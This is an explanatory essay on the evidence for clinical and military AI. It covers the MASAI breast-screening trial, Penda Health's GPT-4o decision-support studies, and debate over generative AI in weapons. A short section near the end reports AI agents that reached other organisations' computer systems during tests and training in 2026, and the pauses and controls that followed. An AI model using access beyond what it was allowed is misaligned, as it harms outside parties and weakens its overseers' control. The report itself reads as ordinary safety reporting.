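| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the software made interval cancers more common. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower with the software, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The software therefore narrowly passed, but the trial doesn't show that it prevents interval cancers. At these rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true reduction of 12 per cent.

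*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in medical reasoning, treats the MASAI trial's three analyses separately because they concern different groups and outcomes. The first covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without. That difference just missed statistical significance, so at that stage the results supported only the claim that detection had not declined.

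### Seventy-five more cancers detected, eleven fewer missed

The rates in the table imply that the software group had about 75 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors therefore diagnosed about 65 more cancers in that group overall. Two randomly assigned groups of almost equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, so the surplus needs an explanation.

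Part of it may be chance. Another part is probably cancers that radiologists would have found at the next screening without the software. The rest would be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy she does not need.

The European panel favours the hopeful explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Early detection should find cancers like these, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm. In the first analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue, and many in situ cancers never do.

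Overdiagnosis also makes the rise in sensitivity harder to interpret, because every harmless cancer that a radiologist detects counts as a success. Without the extra detections, the software group's lower number of interval cancers would have given a sensitivity of about 76 per cent instead of 80.5. The next round of screening could help to settle whether the extra cancers were harmless. If the software mostly found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in that round in the software group than in the other group.

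### What a trial adds to an accuracy test

An accuracy test measures how well a program reads stored images. MASAI measured radiologists and software working together on ordinary women, nearly all of them healthy, so its results include any harm from false marks or misplaced trust in the software. Random assignment made the two groups alike, which Fenton's comparison of clinics before and after they adopted computer-aided detection could not guarantee. The researchers also kept counting cancers after the screening, so they learned of some that both the radiologists and the software had missed.

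Even this doesn't show that fewer women die. Deaths from breast cancer among screened women are rare and come years later, so a trial that measured deaths would have to be much larger and longer.

Studies of routine use are larger but isolate the software's effect less clearly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines the German programme, which also uses two independent readers. The European panel mentions one study without random assignment in which the detection rate was 18 per cent higher and the share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis rose by 20 per cent. These results agree with MASAI's, but radiologists who use new software may differ from those who don't.

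### Updates, wrong locations and other countries

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5 per cent with version 2.1 and 45.0 per cent with version 1.7.

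The update would therefore send more detectable cancers to a second reader without flagging more of the ones that radiologists had missed. That seems to be an improvement, but a comparison on stored images can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. People misjudged ImageChecker because they lacked the same evidence. Programmes can't run a full trial of every version, since MASAI took nearly five years from its first participant to its main result. They could run a new version alongside the old one without showing radiologists its scores, compare the two sets of scores, and then track recall and interval cancer rates after the change.

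A high score can also accompany a mark in the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers in women screened with tomosynthesis, a newer kind of mammogram that shows the breast in thin layers. The software marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong one in 11. A radiologist who checks a wrong mark and finds healthy tissue may clear a woman who has cancer elsewhere in the breast. Radiologists could see no sign of cancer on 19 of the 46 examinations even in hindsight, so better reading would probably not have helped in those cases.

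Over-reliance may grow as radiologists get used to good software, and a trial that enrolled women for 20 months gives little evidence about habits that form over ten years. One protection is to have the radiologists decide first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. Cases with a high enough software score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This keeps the radiologists' judgements independent, but it saves much less work than MASAI's routing.

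MASAI also took place in a single country's programme. Breast density, X-ray machines and radiologists' habits vary, and each can affect the results. In November 2026 England began a trial with nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial has 30 sites, and if it succeeds, most images may need only one specialist, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Recruitment will take three years. British women usually wait three years between screenings, so there will be more interval cancers to count, but a full count is unlikely before the early 2030s.

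### One technology or two

The older software failed the three-part test. Researchers had identified its main failure modes by 2007 and confirmed the lack of benefit by 2015. There was a written mitigation for over-reliance, but nobody showed that it worked in American clinics. The software was used very widely, and that experience counted against it. In 2020 the FDA moved ImageChecker into a lower risk class, which generally means lighter requirements for the makers of similar devices, but this regulatory decision added no evidence of benefit.

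The newer software does better. In Sweden, a second reader checked high-scoring examinations as a safeguard, and a trial of more than 100,000 women tested the software and this safeguard together. That version of the software is close to mature for use in the Swedish programme, though overdiagnosis remains the main doubt. Programmes elsewhere still need evidence from their own clinics.

If computer-aided breast screening is one technology, it took 28 years from approval to a favourable result on interval cancers, close to Cummings's thirty years for drones. The case for treating it as one is that radiologists have had the same task throughout, and the English trial of 2008 had already tested replacing one reader. But most of the first 17 years were spent spreading a product and then finding that it didn't help. The programs that followed work differently, so we can learn little about them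 from the old programs' flaws and hours of clinical use.

Computer-aided breast screening makes more sense as two technologies within one medical practice. Developers started again with deep learning, much as the Reaper was a new aircraft after the Predator. They kept the knowledge of how to test the software, above all that good results on stored images can disappear in the clinic. American insurers could have asked for a trial like MASAI before they began paying for the older software in 2002. Researchers in England had tested that software in a randomised trial of 31,057 women by 2008, so the method was available long before deep learning was.

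## Language models in clinics and weapons

The Swedish breast-screening trial took nearly five years to reach its main result, and it tested one version of one program. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own, and companies often replace one within months. Even so, clinics and armies have begun using these models in safety-critical work.

### Why maturity is hard to judge

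A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature *T*, the probability of word *i* is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *z*ᵢ is the model's score for that word. Suppose two words have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the less likely word comes up less than 2 per cent of the time. But one different word can change everything after it, and a consistent answer can still be wrong. Testers therefore have to run each case many times. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some case once in 50 attempts, they need 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

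The operating domain is also open-ended. In a clinic, a model has to deal with whatever a clinician types about any patient. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had earlier built decision trees into its patient records to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that the trees and other improvements raised adherence to guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent within a year. Engineers can check every branch of a decision tree, but the trees couldn't help with most of what Penda's clinicians saw.

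Frequent model changes add to the difficulty. Staff can easily swap models in Penda's current tool, but test results for the old model don't show how the new one will behave.

### The 2025 study at Penda Health

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for mistakes, but the officer makes the final decision. Each time the officer leaves a completed field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a colour and a reason. Green means no concern, yellow shows a bell that the officer may ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

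Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, studied the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the period after the first month, and its error rates are calculated from the reductions in the paper.

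| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Even with the tool, the panel found a treatment error in about half of the visits. The doctors on the panel judged only the written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their disagreement should hide a real difference more than create a false one, because they didn't know which clinicians had the tool.

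OpenAI paid for the study and chose the panel. Ratings of the notes by two OpenAI models showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, of about 19 and 22 per cent, but these ratings may have been biased towards notes that a related model had helped to shape. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered.

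### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

At first the warnings made little difference. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. It ran the software for both groups but hid its warnings from clinicians in the comparison group. At the start of the study, that share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups.

Staff watched clinicians at work and found that answers arrived too late because the system slowed down when many clinics used it at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, when a warning about the prescription was of little use, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also appointed an experienced colleague at each clinic to help the others, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'.

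The rate fell to 20 per cent with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent without it. Treatment errors were 4.3 per cent lower in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7 per cent lower afterwards. Clinicians also began to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of visits with a red warning at the first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent.

A clinician whose ranking depends on unresolved warnings has a reason to accept bad advice. This is a drawback because the main protection against such advice is a clinician who is willing to reject it.

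### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that began four days after the study ended and measured what happened to patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, and again assigned the tool to officers at random. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers did not.

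After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with an interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the other. The adjusted result is weak evidence of a benefit, though it doesn't rule one out.

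The tool did improve the notes again, and it cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credits it with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant, but a single case doesn't show how often the tool helps.

In the trial, an expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda's earlier check of 100 outputs from an older version found none harmful, though one case had too little information to judge. By the rule of three, the other 99 results are consistent with a harm rate of up to 3 per cent. The two checks covered different versions and kinds of output, but the earlier one was too small to show that bad advice was rare.

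Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, clinicians were probably ignoring good advice more often than accepting bad advice. Still, this is a poor result for a design that relies on the clinician's judgement. The trial offered no incentives for use, which may be one reason its effect on patients was unclear.

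Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. With 4,693 patients, that result rules out only rates of serious harm above about one in 1,560. There could still be up to about 250 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Korom nevertheless told Time that the earlier findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda".

None of this supports using a language model without a clinician. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* advises patients not to rely on public models for a diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care.

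### Cummings's case against generative AI in weapons

Generative AI models, including language models, produce text, images or sound. They sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false output that looks plausible. In the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings called for a moratorium on using them to control or direct weapons until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers can test on physical ranges.

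In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) still calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons. But she now says an outright ban on AI in weapons is impractical because homes and commercial aircraft use the same technology. She wants physical tests and certification by people instead.

Cummings mainly argues that war is full of uncertainty and that generative AI adds to it. In 1991 US forces bombed an Iraqi factory that had a sign in English saying it made baby milk. The United States said it was a biological weapons plant, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Someone deciding whether to attack had to judge whether the sign was a trick, what the plant had made before and whether the Iraqis could have converted it. Cummings thinks generative AI can't make such judgements reliably.

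She also does not think human supervision would solve the problem, because weapons act too fast and operators under pressure tend to accept whatever a machine recommends. Suppose a system proposes 200 targets and 10 are wrong. Reviewers who catch nine in ten errors let one wrong target through, but if they are rushed and catch only half, they let five through.

Much of her evidence concerns GPT-4, a model from 2023. She cites success rates of 10 to 15 per cent in planning routes, and hallucination rates from 29 per cent in scientific writing to 79 per cent in one of OpenAI's tests. Newer models are much better, at least at mathematics, and hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often a weapon would err today. Her strongest objection is that nobody can predict which outputs will be wrong, and that would still apply if the average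 error rate were lower.

Cummings's comparison with self-driving cars is less convincing in its details. She attributes half of their crashes in California in 2023 to possible false detections, in which a car brakes for nothing and the driver behind hits it. But a high share of rear-end crashes doesn't show that false braking is common. Such crashes make up a large share of Waymo's total because its other crashes have fallen further. Her 2025 paper also gives a lower figure, about 20 per cent. The Cruise collision supports her broader point that self-driving cars fail on real roads in ways their developers did not foresee.

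Cummings's 2025 paper also gives another version of the thirty-year figure, from 1965, when she dates the start of modern military drones, to the Predator's first deployment in 1995. She contrasts this with generative AI, which had no military development and took six years to go from a founding paper in 2014 to a commercial language model in 2020. She argues that testers would have found the failure modes in the missing years. But the Predator's early accident record shows that it was not safe in 1995. Much of the work remained to be done in service even after thirty years of development, which makes a six-year path into weapons look even riskier.

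### The case for bounded military use

The best reply to Cummings accepts many of her facts. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) argue in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that the US Army should introduce generative AI methodically into military decision-making. They examined the Donovan system and found that it lacked computational and geospatial reasoning, two weaknesses that Cummings also lists. They compare the technology to early tanks and aeroplanes, and warn against both neglecting it and believing exaggerated claims about it.

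This position is strong because Cummings herself accepts that such systems can't mature without real-world exposure. Planning can provide some of that exposure at lower risk, because officers may have hours to check a draft plan, and a wrong distance does no harm if someone corrects it before anyone acts.

Other officials want to go further. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. His dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons followed a debate about missile defence. Missile defence is the hardest case for Cummings, because a person may have no time to approve an interception, and failing to intercept can also kill people. But this case supports using fast automation,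 not generative AI. Most AI in weapons today follows written rules, which engineers can test much more thoroughly than generative AI.

A planning tool is also hard to keep within its limits during a war. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of fighting, commanders work through their target lists and demand more. The outlet found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users' judgement. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service reached 1.5 million users in six months. A model that isn't connected to a weapon can still influence a strike if a hurried officer copies its suggestions into a target list.

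Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that this spread into new kinds of operation is more urgent than full autonomy, and asks Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee text that would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and create a central record of failures and near misses. The record could matter more for maturity than the ban, because militaries rarely publish their failures, whereas Cummings says airlines solved many of their automation problems in the 1990s by sharing accident reports.

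Using generative AI for planning is defensible if people have time to check the plans and the Pentagon measures how many errors they catch. Success at planning would provide little evidence about whether it could safely control a weapon.

### Agents that reached outside their tests

An AI agent is a model that can act, for example by running programs. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported that OpenAI had strengthened its internal controls and paused work that did not meet them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes further pauses in training. Both companies also promised to let outside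 evaluators work inside them.

The Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent reached an outside service during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. That month it also said that developers should have to present a safety case before continuing frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models.

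A pause prevents harm while it lasts but does not fix the fault. The safeguards installed before the September incident were not enough to prevent it. The tests themselves caused the harm, although engineers usually treat testing as the safe stage before deployment. A safety case written only for the finished product would miss this hazard, so OpenAI's proposal to require one earlier makes sense. The physical ranges that Cummings wants for weapons would need the same protection.

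### Known fixes and installed ones

| Failure mode | Known mitigation | Installed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice to a clinician | Local guidelines in the model's instructions, and a clinician who decides | Yes at Penda, but experts often disagreed with the clinicians' decisions |
| Clinicians ignoring good warnings | Fewer and faster warnings, coaching | Yes in the 2025 study, but the later trial used no incentives |
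| Clinicians losing skills as they rely on the tool | None proven | No |
| A generative model choosing a wrong target | Keeping it out of weapon control, and careful human review of plans | Partly in policy, with no public test results |
| Agents reaching outside systems | Isolation and tighter controls | Strengthened in 2026, but another incident followed |

Penda comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because it knows several of its tool's failure modes and monitors its safeguards every day. It still lacks enough evidence about the tool's effects on patients' health and about rare harms. Generative AI in weapons meets none of the three conditions, at least on the public record.

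### Whether faster progress helps

A better model can reduce mistakes immediately. Much of what Penda learned about timing, warning thresholds and coaching should also carry over to the next model, as lessons from the Predator did to the Reaper. But Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one model at one time. A new model may make mistakes in cases where clinicians had learned to trust the old one.

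The effect of fast progress depends on how common the error is. Penda's software calls the model over 8,000 times a day, so staff can detect a frequent fault in a new version within weeks. The trial's researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in rarer harms, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take about 2.4 years. By then Penda would probably want a newer model, and much of the work of measuring these harms would have to start again with each replacement.

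As with breast-screening software, running the new model silently beside the old one could save some of that work. If the two gave equivalent advice in 95 visits out of 100, much of the old evidence would still apply to those visits, and doctors could concentrate on reviewing the other five. Staff would still have to introduce the new model gradually and watch how clinicians respond.

The method would be much less useful for weapons. A silent run can compare two models' choices of target, but people may never learn which choice was right. An enemy who discovers how a model works can also change tactics to deceive it.
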